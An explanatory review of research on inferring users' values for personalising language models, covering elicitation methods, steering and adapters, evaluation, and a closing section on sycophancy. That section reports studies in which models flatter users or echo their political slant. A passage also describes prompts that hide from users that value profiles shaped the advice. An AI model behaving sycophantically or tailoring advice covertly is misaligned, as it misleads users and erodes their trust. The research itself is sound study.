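Yun and colleagues had 20 people in their twenties exchange casual messages with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4, for 7 to 52 days. A language model extracted two topics from each overlapping group of four messages. A model also used the chats to fill in the 57-item Schwartz values questionnaire for each person, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

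The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Participants also complained that it relied too heavily on what they happened to say. People mostly chat about what is going on in their lives and may never mention the values they take for granted. The method has another drawback for Ana, because it stores weeks of conversations, the sort of record she says she does not want anyone to keep.

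Some systems update the profile during the conversation. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, train a model to list the user's attributes after each message and reward the list by this formula:

reward = 2 × correct attributes / (attributes listed + true attributes)

GPT-4o-mini simulates users from written profiles and reveals their attributes gradually. If a user has four attributes and the model being trained lists three, two of them correctly, the reward is 4/7, or 0.57. An additional reward depends on whether the reply suits the profile.

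These simulated users behave consistently with their profiles, so the training includes few people like Ana. Simulation may also work worst on the tasks that depend most on values. Li and colleagues found that language models could simulate people's choices of articles well, but not their moral judgements.

The table compares the routes. The last column is a guess at the profile each would produce for Ana.

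| Route | Effort for the user | Typical error | Likely profile of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Dozens of questions, sometimes over 100 | Leaves out some values; tired answers | Values security and independence |
| Choices between two answers | One click each, but many clicks | Mistakes a liking for style for a value | Values convenience |
| Questions written by a model | About five minutes | Misses an important trade-off | Depends on the questions |
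| Past ratings in words | None | Gives a neat but false explanation | Values convenience |
| Ordinary chat | None, but some loss of privacy | Gives too much weight to what came up | Values privacy, if she talks about it |

### How VISTA turns a few answers into a steering signal

VISTA reduces the burden of a long survey by choosing which questions to ask and when to stop. It also converts the answers into a signal that changes a language model's output without retraining the model.

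The system first estimates Ana's values. For each answer, it converts the statement she agreed with into an embedding. A small network called an encoder combines the embeddings and produces a mean and a spread for each of the 32 numbers in her profile. Together these define a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the profiles she might have, given her answers. A large spread means that the number is still uncertain.

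The 32 numbers have no labels. Their meaning comes from training, in which another network uses them to predict survey answers that the encoder was not given. This training can fail because the networks can do fairly well by ignoring the individual and predicting the most popular answer. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues pair each respondent with an artificial one whose yes/no answers are all reversed, and train the encoder to produce opposite profiles for the two. For a new user, the system can also adjust the mean in 100 small steps to fit that person's answers better, with a penalty for moving far from the encoder's estimate.

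VISTA then changes the language model's behaviour by using a hypernetwork, a network whose output changes how another network behaves, to turn the mean profile into a steering vector. At every token, it adds this vector to the activations (the lists of numbers a layer produces as it processes text) at layer 10 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The hypernetwork learns from real respondents' answers to multiple-choice questions, while Llama's parameters stay fixed. For free text, a larger hypernetwork produces a soft prompt of 16 vectors instead.

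The steering vector has the same length for every user. Only its direction differs, and that depends only on the mean of the posterior. The system therefore steers responses as strongly when the posterior for a user is very uncertain as when it is based on good evidence.

### Choosing the next question

VISTA chooses its questions by how much information their answers are likely to provide. Suppose Ana has only two possible profiles, "privacy first" and "convenience first", each with a probability of 50%. The system can ask one of two questions. The table gives the chance of a yes to each question under each profile.

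| Question | Privacy first | Convenience first | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does privacy matter to you? | 95% | 85% | 0.02 bits |
| Would you spend ten minutes on settings to stop an app tracking you? | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |

The last column uses entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a yes/no question with a probability p of yes, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

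Entropy is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely, and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information is the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the profile were known:

expected information = H(overall chance of yes) − average of H(chance of yes under each profile)

For the question about settings, the overall chance of a yes is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either profile, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.72 bits, and subtracting this from the first term leaves 0.28 bits. A yes would raise the probability of "privacy first" from 50% to 80%, and a no would lower it to 20%. For the general question, a yes would raise it only to 53%, because almost everyone says yes.

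This calculation measures information about the profile, whereas VISTA's score, expected predictive information gain, measures information about the other answers the system needs to predict. Suppose a privacy-first user would want the more private messaging app 90% of the time and a convenience-first user 10%. The question about settings scores 0.17 bits for predicting that choice, and the general question scores 0.01. If the assistant only had to suggest recipes, and both users had the same taste in food, both questions would score zero.

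The real system has a continuous range of profiles instead of two. It draws 64 from the posterior, estimates how a person with each profile would answer the remaining questions, and asks the question with the highest score. It then updates the posterior and repeats until the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the best score at the start. On the World Values Survey, it asked about 8 of the 131 questions on average. So far, Xu and colleagues have tested this way of choosing questions only for multiple-choice predictions.

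Other methods, such as BED-LLM, apply the same idea to profiles written in words. In the version of BED-LLM that Xu and colleagues tested, a language model writes 1,500 short profiles of imaginary people. The system asks the user the question that should best distinguish between these profiles, then uses the answer to update the probability of each one.

VISTA's questions, however well chosen, cannot show whether Ana acts on her answers. She could say she would spend ten minutes on settings and then never open them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that surveys are not behaviour, and that how well a profile based on value questions works for concrete dilemmas is still an open question. To detect the conflict in Ana's case, the system would also need data on her actual choices and how much effort each option required.

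### Selecting the values that matter for a question

A profile covers many values, and most of them are irrelevant to any one question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore select two values for each question before changing the answer. A language model rates the relevance of each of the 19 Schwartz values to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value, measured relative to her own average, and picks the two values with the highest products.

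Suppose Ana asks whether to let a pharmacy app track her location so it can remind her to collect prescriptions. The table shows invented results for four of the values.

| Value | Relevance | Ana's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Independence of action | 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Hedonism | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Tradition | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |

The system selects security and independence. Tradition is Ana's highest-scoring value but isn't relevant to the question. Hedonism, perhaps the closest of the 19 values to convenience, is relevant but matters less to her than her other values do.

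Taken literally, the formula fails if Ana scores below her own average on every relevant value. All the relevant products would then be negative, and the irrelevant values, at zero, would rank highest. The software would need to exclude irrelevant values first.

Many requests involve no values, and the system leaves those answers unchanged. To estimate how often values conflict in real use, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model classify 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. It classified 92 as requests for personal advice, of which 23 involved a conflict between values. This probably understates the need for value profiles, since conflicts can also arise later in a conversation or in other kinds of task.

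### How a profile changes the answer

Poole and Jahanbakhsh define the two selected values in the prompt and instruct the model to give advice consistent with them. They also name up to two relevant values that matter less to the user, such as hedonism for Ana, and instruct the model to give these lower priority.

In their prompt, Poole and Jahanbakhsh tell the model that the person "STRONGLY values" the selected values, however high or low the scores. They also tell it not to name the values in its answer, so Ana could not tell from the advice that a profile had shaped it. They recognise that the same technique could help someone manipulate a user, and suggest disclosing when a system has tailored its content to a user's values.

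**Activation steering.** A developer can also change the model's activations directly. For each Schwartz value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected about 137 pairs of short answers, in which one answer expresses the value and the other does not. They ran the model on both and used the main direction of difference between the activations as that value's steering vector. When the model answers a user, the software adds the vectors for the two selected values at several layers:

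new activations = old activations + α × (vector for value 1 + vector for value 2)

The strength α is the same for everyone, so a user who scores slightly above her own average on a selected value gets the same adjustment as one who scores far above hers. If the two values conflict, their vectors may partly cancel out.

Zhu and colleagues instead find directions for each individual. They pair statements from the person's questionnaire with the answers "yes" and "no", and record the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. They then find the heads whose activations best separate agreement from disagreement and shift them in the matching direction. The method stores only about 1,000 numbers per user. VISTA also produces a vector for each user, but its hypernetwork computes it from the profile, so VISTA doesn't need a new search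 for each user.

**Adapters.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds small tables of trainable parameters to a model and leaves the original parameters fixed. For example, one of the original tables in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of the size Poole and Jahanbakhsh use changes that table's effect with two narrow tables that together contain about 131,000 numbers.

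They train one adapter for each of the nineteen Schwartz values, using DPO on longer versions of the paired answers. The preferred answer in each pair expresses the value. For Ana's question about the pharmacy app, the system would combine the adapters for security and independence. The same nineteen adapters can serve any number of users, whereas a separate adapter for every user would need training data from each one. In their automatic evaluation, combining adapters with the targeted prompt produced the answers that best matched the user's profile.

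**Reward models conditioned on the user.** A personalised reward model scores each answer for a particular user. Xu and colleagues describe several versions. In LoRe, a low-rank reward model from Bose and colleagues (2025), everyone shares a few basic rewards but gives them different weights:

reward for Ana = weight 1 × basic reward 1 + weight 2 × basic reward 2 + …

Suppose one basic reward measures privacy and the other measures ease of use. The private messaging app scores 2 for privacy and 0 for ease, while the convenient one scores 0 and 2. Weights based on Ana's choices might be 0.3 for privacy and 0.7 for ease, which gives the apps rewards of 0.6 and 1.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that she prefers the convenient app is then 69%. Weights based on what she says might be reversed, which would lower the probability to 31%, and the reward model provides no way to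 decide which evidence to use.

Variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024) infers a posterior over a hidden user profile from the user's choices, and the reward model uses this profile to score each answer. VISTA builds on this method to infer values. A system can apply the reward by generating several answers and picking the highest-scoring one, or by using the reward to guide the model's wording as it writes. Both approaches take more computing than adding one vector.

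Ana could edit a written profile to say that she cares about privacy in messages but not in shopping, which she could not do with a list of 32 unlabelled numbers. A prompt needs more computing as the system adds answers to it, while a steering vector stays the same size. For contested values, being able to correct the profile seems worth some extra computing.

### Values that form or change

These methods assume that Ana already has values for a system to discover. Critics can object that people often work out what they value only when asked, so the question helps form the values they report. Ana says yes if an assistant asks whether privacy matters to her, but she might describe herself differently if it first asked how many hours a year she would spend on privacy settings.

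Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's questions swayed people by comparing those who had answered them with those who had written their own descriptions. They found no clear difference in how often the two groups said yes to the test items, so the questions do not seem to have pushed people strongly in one direction.

This is weak evidence against the broader objection, though. Writing a description also makes people think about what they want, and the comparison had no group that neither wrote a description nor answered questions. Individuals could also have shifted in opposite directions without changing the group's average. Li and colleagues report that the questions raised considerations users had not anticipated, so some participants may well have formed their views during the session.

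A value that someone forms in response to a question can still be a good basis for advice if it is stable. Suppose Ana considers a trade-off for the first time. Her answer is useful if she gives it again a week later when the question is worded differently, but if it changes with the wording, her profile mostly reflects how the question was phrased. An assistant could check this by rewording and repeating a few questions. To measure the effect of asking, researchers could question a random half of users about privacy, then compare the settings the two halves choose over the following month.

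Values can also change after the system has recorded them. Researchers use Schwartz's values partly because people's priorities among them are thought to be fairly stable, but how someone applies a value can change quickly. Ana might start rejecting trackers after a data leak, or after learning what they collect. Xu and colleagues propose eliciting a profile once and reusing it, which could leave Ana's out of date. The model trained by Zhao and colleagues updates its profile after every message, but its simulated users have fixed preferences, so it learns to find out more about an unchanging person rather than to notice when someone has changed.

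It would be safer for the assistant to record what Ana says and what she does separately, with a date for each. "Says privacy matters most" and "chose the quicker sign-in 12 times out of 12" can both be true, and averaging them would hide the conflict. When she asks for a messaging app, the assistant could look for one that is both private and easy to use. If there isn't one, it could explain what each app collects and how long the private one takes to set up, then ask which she prefers. It could reasonably rely on her past choices for cookie banners, since asking about every one would be a nuisance, but they are a poor guide for an app that stores her medical records, because a mistake would be much harder to undo.

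## How well elicited values match the person

A value profile can be right in one way and wrong in another. Suppose Ana says privacy matters most to her but usually picks the convenient app, and an assistant concludes that she puts convenience first. That profile may correctly predict her next choice, but the assistant's advice may not reflect it. Even if Ana admits that the profile describes her, she may not want advice based on it.

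Evaluations often fail to separate whether a profile predicts a person's other judgements, whether answers express that profile, and whether people want such answers. The evidence is best on the first question. Profiles do predict other judgements, but often only slightly better than guesses made without any information about the person. Methods for making answers express a profile work by automatic measures, though human readers notice less of a difference. There is little evidence on whether people want these answers.

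### Predicting a person's other judgements

Researchers test a profile by building it from some of a person's answers and checking how well it predicts the rest. The result means little without a baseline. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a system that predicts agreement for everyone will be right 90% of the time. A useful profile should therefore beat predictions based on the most common answer. It should also beat predictions from demographics, since otherwise a form asking for age and politics would work as well. Comparing its predictions with those made from the person's raw past answers shows how much useful information the profile has lost.

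In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen and colleagues made all of these comparisons. Their four large datasets cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. They trained the predicting model on half of the people and tested it on the other half. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved the predictions on all four datasets and kept over 70% of the useful information in the raw ratings:

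share kept = (loss with no information − loss with profile) / (loss with no information − loss with raw ratings)

The 70% is the share of the information in the raw ratings that the profiles kept, not the share of people's judgements they predicted. Suppose the loss is 0.90 with no information, 0.80 with the raw ratings and 0.83 with the profile. The profile has kept 70% of the information (0.07/0.10), but it has raised the typical probability given to the person's actual rating only from 41% to 44%, compared with 45% for the raw ratings.

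Demographics usually added little, except on the opinion survey, where political affiliation predicted answers well and demographics predicted answers better than the profiles did. Using both generally gave the best predictions.

Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. These shared profiles predicted political opinions and toxicity ratings about as well as individual profiles did, so much of what an individual profile captures on these subjects may be which group the person belongs to. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements.

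Xu and colleagues ran similar tests on VISTA, which infers a profile from survey answers and uses it to steer Llama 3 8B. They also gave the model another person's profile, to check that any gain came from having the right one. The table shows the percentage of hidden answers each method got right, and its last column gives the approximate score for giving everyone the most common answer. PrimeX contains Americans' opinions on medicine, science and risk, which VISTA predicted from 18 answers about what the world is like in general. Food2D uses simulated people.

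| Dataset | Own profile | Average profile | Another person's profile | Own answers in the prompt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 64.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 73 |
| PrimeX | 63.3 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 62 |
| Food2D | 61.4 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 50 |

The right profile helped on every dataset. But on the World Values Survey, the steered model did about 8 percentage points worse than a system that gives everyone the most common answer. On PrimeX, it did only about 1 point better.

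VISTA's own prediction network, which uses the profile without Llama, got 78.9% of the hidden World Values Survey answers right, compared with 72.7% with an average profile. The profile therefore does not seem to be the problem, so most of the loss happens when the steering vector has to change what Llama chooses. A developer who only wants to predict someone's survey answers would do better to leave out the language model.

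After about 8 questions, VISTA's short questionnaire achieved 94% of the gain from using a respondent's full history, but that gain was small. A standard adaptive test achieved at most 42% of it. The difference between the two was 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, so the full gain must have been only about 3 points. Still, the questionnaire can be cut from 131 questions to about 8 with little loss of accuracy.

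### Expressing the profile in an answer

When a model writes free text, a judge has to identify which values the text expresses. For PrimeX, Xu and colleagues had Llama write opinions for 686 people, used another language model to identify which side each text took, and compared that side with the person's own survey answer. This tests prediction and expression together, because a text can differ from the person's answer if the profile is wrong or if Llama does not follow it.

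VISTA's texts matched people's answers 1.2 percentage points more often when it used their own profile than when it used an average one. It was the only method with a statistically significant gain. The difference was small even for people with minority views, who have the most to gain. Using their own profile moved the text to their side in 8.1% of cases and away from it in 5.7%.

When the prompt described the person, about 78% of the texts recited the person's general beliefs about the world, such as that everything happens for a reason, even though the question was about something else. Less than 1% of VISTA's texts did this. On Food2D, VISTA's suggestions suited simulated users 4.4 points better than those from a prompt that described their true tastes in words, and about as well as those from a prompt that also gave the tastes as numbers.

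Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested more directly whether answers express a person's values. They generated advice for the Schwartz value profiles of 152 people and had GPT-4o mini rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly each answer reflected each value. They then compared these ratings with the person's scores, using only the values relevant to the question.

Suppose Ana asks again about the pharmacy app that tracks her location, but this time the prescriptions are for her mother. Caring for others is now relevant, along with security, independence and hedonism. The table shows Ana's scores and invented ratings for one answer.

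| Value | Ana's score | Her rank | Rating of the answer | Rank in the answer | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | +1.2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Independence of action | +0.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Caring for others | +0.1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hedonism | −0.6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well the two orders agree. If no values are tied, it is:

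ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is 4 and the squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. ρ ranges from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. The answer gets security right but gives far too little weight to independence, Ana's second priority.

Rank correlation ignores how large the differences are. If Ana's priorities were split 40/30/20/10 across the four values, an answer with a split of 85/9/4/2 would have a perfect rank correlation while barely mentioning anything except security. Jensen-Shannon divergence detects this. It compares both distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

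JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The divergence is about 0.11 in this example, using natural logarithms.

Top-k overlap is the number of values that appear in both top-k lists divided by the number that appear in either. Ana and the answer in the table both rank security first, so the overlap is 1 for k = 1. Their top-two lists contain three different values and share only security, so the overlap is 0.33 for k = 2. For k = 3 it is 0.5, but that is the lowest possible score, because any two sets of three values chosen from four must share at least two. This may partly explain why even answers without personalisation averaged 0.53 for k = 3 in the study.

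The next table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o rated the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Information or method | Rank correlation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Top-2 overlap | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.176 | 0.37 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 0.172 | 0.37 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.152 | 0.45 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 0.141 | 0.50 | 3.81 |
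| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 0.133 | 0.56 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.52 | 0.126 | 0.61 | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference. Selecting the relevant values worked better than providing the full profile, on both expression and reasoning. However, without the instruction to give some relevant values lower priority, the rank correlation for the selected values fell to about 0.30, close to that for the full profile. Selecting relevant values may therefore help mainly when the prompt also includes that instruction.

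The adapters matched profiles best but lowered reasoning quality by about 0.6 points. Some of this drop could come from how the judge scores, since it gave lower scores to advice based on personal goals such as status and pleasure, even when only the prompt had changed. When 52 people rated a sample of the same answers, their average score fell less, from 4.10 without personalisation to 3.88 with adapters, compared with a fall from 3.97 to 3.41 for the judge. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt alone reached a rank correlation of 0.54 and the adapters raised it only to 0.59, so retraining may not be worthwhile for a model that follows instructions well.

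Some users also got a closer match than others. With adapters, the average divergence was 0.107 for people who most valued protecting nature and 0.163 for those who most valued dominance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Llama's cautious, prosocial defaults make values like dominance harder to express.

Human readers noticed a smaller change than the automatic scores might suggest. In a second study, 51 people rated how strongly answers emphasised particular values. The selected values scored 4.62 out of 6 when the prompt named them and 4.44 without personalisation. Ratings of other values hardly changed, so the prompt had the intended effect, though a small one. The study did not include steering or adapters, which might have produced a more visible difference.

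### Recognising and wanting the result

Yun and colleagues asked 20 people to judge directly what a model had inferred about them from about a month of chats with Day. Each participant discussed these inferences in a two-hour interview. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and were mostly students or recent graduates, so their reactions may not be typical.

Participants began the interview by exploring a map of topics extracted from their chats, which showed the model's reasoning and the messages behind each topic. When asked whether the map represented their values accurately, they gave it an average of 3.95 out of 5. Some found connections they had not noticed themselves, while others felt exposed.

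To test embodiment, the researchers had a model answer five questions as if it were the participant. One question was about wealth and another was about community versus individual freedom. Participants wrote the other three as questions they would ask a potential friend. They rated four versions of each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the model had produced them.

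| Basis for the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with Day | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Schwartz questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The questionnaire did almost as well as a month of conversation, although it gave the model only 19 numbers. Chats helped with personal details and tone. But the ratings combine content and style, so an answer could score well for copying someone's phrasing while getting their view wrong. Answers based on random values still scored around the middle of the scale, and some participants explained that these answers were pleasant or general enough to fit almost anyone.

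The last part of the study compared each person's own questionnaire answers with those a model gave based on their chats. The ratings were identical 30% of the time and within one point 64% of the time. Ratings picked at random from the six-point scale would be within one point 44% of the time, so the 64% is less impressive than it looks. When participants saw both profiles as unlabelled charts, 15 preferred their own and 5 preferred the model's.

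Participants sometimes had good reason to prefer the model's chart. One realised that she had misread some survey questions, and another thought she had avoided strong answers out of habit. A questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a profile.

The model's explanations could also lead people to abandon accurate answers. One man had rated national security 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2, explaining that he did not really think about it, but the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, he agreed with the model. Yun and colleagues treat his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, but this is weak evidence that the model had understood theirs, because its explanations could be persuasive even when wrong.

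People can also think a value profile is accurate and object to its existence for that reason. Although 18 participants agreed that the topic map was accurate, 17 of the 20 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles.

### Limits of the data and the judges

Good tests need many judgements from each person, and such data are scarce. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links people's preferences between chatbot answers to their backgrounds. Choosing between chatbot answers is closer to how people use assistants than answering an opinion survey is. But the version Sorensen and colleagues used has about 8,000 choices from 1,400 people, fewer than six each. After they set some aside for testing, a profile might be based on as few as two choices. Their results on PRISM were too noisy to support firm conclusions.

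Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind the Artificial Hivemind study, has the opposite strength because 25 people judged each item, giving 31,250 judgements in all. Some people rated single answers and others chose between two. These data can distinguish an answer that most people find mediocre from one that people disagree about, even if both have the same average score.

Jiang and colleagues found that language models, reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. This is a serious problem for testing personalisation, which matters most when people disagree. If 13 of 25 people prefer one answer and 12 prefer the other, a judge that gives everyone the same verdict will be wrong about at least 12 of them.

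Model judges also have trouble assessing values. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, GPT-4o mini rated how strongly answers expressed each value, and its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.48. The judge Xu and colleagues used for PrimeX could not decide which side 47% of people's real explanations took, though it was right 95% of the time when it did identify a side. Both judges may be good enough to compare methods over thousands of answers, but Ana could not rely on either to judge whether one piece of advice reflects her values.

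Simulating users avoids the shortage of data but makes the problem easier. A Food2D user's taste consists of two numbers, one for spicy food and one for vegetarian food, which determine every choice apart from random noise. Unlike Ana, then, no Food2D user says one thing and does another. Using the right profile instead of an average one raised VISTA's accuracy by 11 percentage points on Food2D, but only by 1.6 and 2.4 points on the two datasets from real people. Results from simulated users alone should therefore be discounted heavily.

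Even when a model matches real people's values more closely, the improvement may come from group stereotypes. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations both when users stated their identity and when they only hinted at it. A model could stereotype people's values in the same way. If it infers that Ana is a young graduate in a city and assumes she holds the views typical of that group, it will often predict her answers better than a population average would.

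Swapping a person's profile with a random person's would not show whether the system had learned about that individual or only about their group, because the random person would probably belong to a different group. A stricter test would swap profiles between people of the same age, education and politics. If the predictions stayed just as good, the system would have learned only about the group. Researchers should also report results separately for people whose views are unusual for their group, since stereotypes are most often wrong about them.

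Measuring user satisfaction would not settle the matter either. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not use people's own judgements as their main measure because users may respond to other qualities of an answer that change with personalisation. Ana might like advice only because it agrees with her, or dislike advice that serves her values well, such as a reminder that the app she wants sells her location data.

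It would be more informative to show her two answers of similar length and tone, one written for her profile and one for somebody else's, without telling her which is which. She could say which one gives the right weight to what she cares about and, separately, which she would rather receive. Asking her again a few weeks after she acts on the advice would help show whether she still endorses it, knowing how it turned out.

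## Whether personalisation makes a model agree with its user

Personalisation often makes language models agree with users when they should not, but by very different amounts. In one test, adding a description of the user raised unwarranted agreement by 0.3 percentage points in one model and by 21.4 in another. Such results bear on a larger argument, that fitting answers to a person strengthens the biases the person already has. It needs five premises:

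1. The user has a slant on some question.
2. The model detects the slant.
3. The model's answers move towards it.
4. The user's belief then hardens.
5. The belief would not have hardened with unadapted answers.

Almost everyone has a slant on something. The second and third premises concern the model's behaviour, so researchers can test them without tracking people's beliefs over time, which the last two require. Models often detect a user's politics, and their answers reliably change when the user states an ideology. But some of the extra agreement doesn't depend on information about the user's views.

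### An early warning and a proposal for limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Personalisation within bounds*, before ChatGPT could remember its users. They expected personalised models to find information faster, suit each user's needs and values, give users more control and feel more empathetic. Society could also gain if the models served people whose dialects, disabilities or values developers had neglected. Several of the risks they list come from taking these benefits too far. Users may come to depend on a very useful model, or reveal too much to an empathetic one. They also warn of profiling, manipulation and, if many people's biases grow stronger at once, political polarisation.

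Their revised version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), divides bias reinforcement into two processes. Selection bias narrows what a user sees, because the system learns from reactions to answers it has already given. Confirmation bias arises when answers mirror the assumptions in the user's questions. Much of the evidence for both came from social media and recommender systems, which are an imperfect comparison because a news feed chooses among existing articles, while an assistant writes new text for each user.

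To limit the risks, Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules:

- **Tier one** covers output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content, which the model's provider must block for everyone.
- **Tier two** covers further restrictions and requirements, which the provider or the company building an application can choose. One example is a requirement to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
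- **Tier three** covers the user's own preferences, within the limits of the other two.

A lower tier cannot override a higher one, so if a company required several viewpoints at tier two, a user preparing for a debate could not get only one side. The scheme specifies who decides, but a developer still has to work out on which questions the model should stop adapting to the user.

### Telling adaptation from sycophancy

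Agreement alone is a poor sign of sycophancy, because users are often right and some questions are theirs to decide. Each row below gives a good way and then a bad way for the model to use the same knowledge of the user.

| Subject | Legitimate adaptation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan food | Leaves the cheese out of a recipe | Agrees that vegans need no source of vitamin B12 |
| A child's cold | Explains to a worried parent, in plain words, why antibiotics won't help | Agrees that antibiotics will cure it |
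| A wealth tax | Picks out the proposals that fit the user's priorities | Explains the whole debate as a question of confiscation, because the user sees it that way |

A recipe can follow the user's preferences, but those preferences don't change what the body needs, and the question about antibiotics has a factual answer. The tax debate is harder because a slanted answer may contain no false sentences. A user's values can reasonably determine which policy suits them, but not which arguments exist. A user who only reads that the tax is confiscation won't learn why other people support it.

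Researchers define sycophancy differently. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish agreement sycophancy, meaning overly agreeable or flattering answers, from perspective sycophancy, meaning answers that reflect the user's viewpoint too closely. The slanted account of the wealth tax is perspective sycophancy, and a model can produce it without telling the user that they are right. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how close is too close requires a value judgement.

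### Whether models detect a user's slant

Jain and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT 4.1 Mini, and 38 students in the United States used it for two weeks to ask the questions they would normally ask a language model. Each student sent 90 messages on average. Two models then guessed each student's political views from the conversation, and the students rated the guesses. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

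Models declined to guess far more often about politics than about personality, probably because most of the conversations were about coursework, writing and practical problems. The second premise therefore seems true of many users but not all. The ratings may also overstate how well the models guessed if the guesses were vague.

The wording of a single question can also carry a political signal. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched pairs of questions about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One version might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". The answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the wording suggested. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight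 models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

This does not prove that the models inferred anything about the user. The phrase "illegal immigrants" carries its own assumptions, and a model trained to continue text may simply produce text that fits them. The effect on a user with strong views could be the same either way, because people tend to use their own side's vocabulary.

### Whether answers move towards the slant

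Early tests stated the user's politics in the prompt, so the model did not have to infer them. According to Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Simmons found in 2023 that models given a liberal or conservative identity produced moral arguments with the biases associated with that identity. Perez and colleagues reported the same year that models tended to repeat back a user's preferred answer and that RLHF could make this worse.

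Newer models still answer differently depending on the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues placed short user biographies before questions from national election surveys, varying ideology, race, gender, age and education. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale in the open-weight models they could test. The gap was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The other four characteristics had little effect, so the models seem to respond much more to a stated ideology than to demographic hints about it.

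Real conversations gave weaker results. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain one policy the government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without the student's conversation history. The students then rated, from 1 to 4, how closely each explanation matched their own views. They gave the two versions different ratings about half the time, but the history did not consistently move the explanations towards their views, and the average rating did not change significantly.

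The explanations written with a student's history did match better when the model had understood the student's politics. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when its understanding was "very accurate" than when it had none. Some of this difference may come from generous students who rated both the model's guess and its explanations highly. The regression cannot rule this out because it does not control for how the same students rated the explanations written without their history.

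Stating one belief has less effect than stating an ideology. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models statements such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", followed by a yes/no question. Half the questions asked whether the belief was true, and half asked whether its opposite was. The researchers also had the user state the opposite belief, so a model with a fixed view would side with the user exactly half the time. Other prompts told the model to focus on evidence either for or against the user's view.

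| Model | Follows the instruction to support or challenge | Sides with a stated belief | Sides against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% | 48.3% |

All six models followed the instructions more often than chance, but only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano sided with the stated belief significantly more than half the time. Qwen's 56.5% is the rate expected if it followed the user on 13% of the prompts and kept to a fixed view on the rest. Gemini may have leaned towards the user too. It sided with the belief more often than against it, but the result was not significant because the test counted non-committal answers as failures to agree. However, Adas and colleagues treated the ten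 runs of each prompt as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

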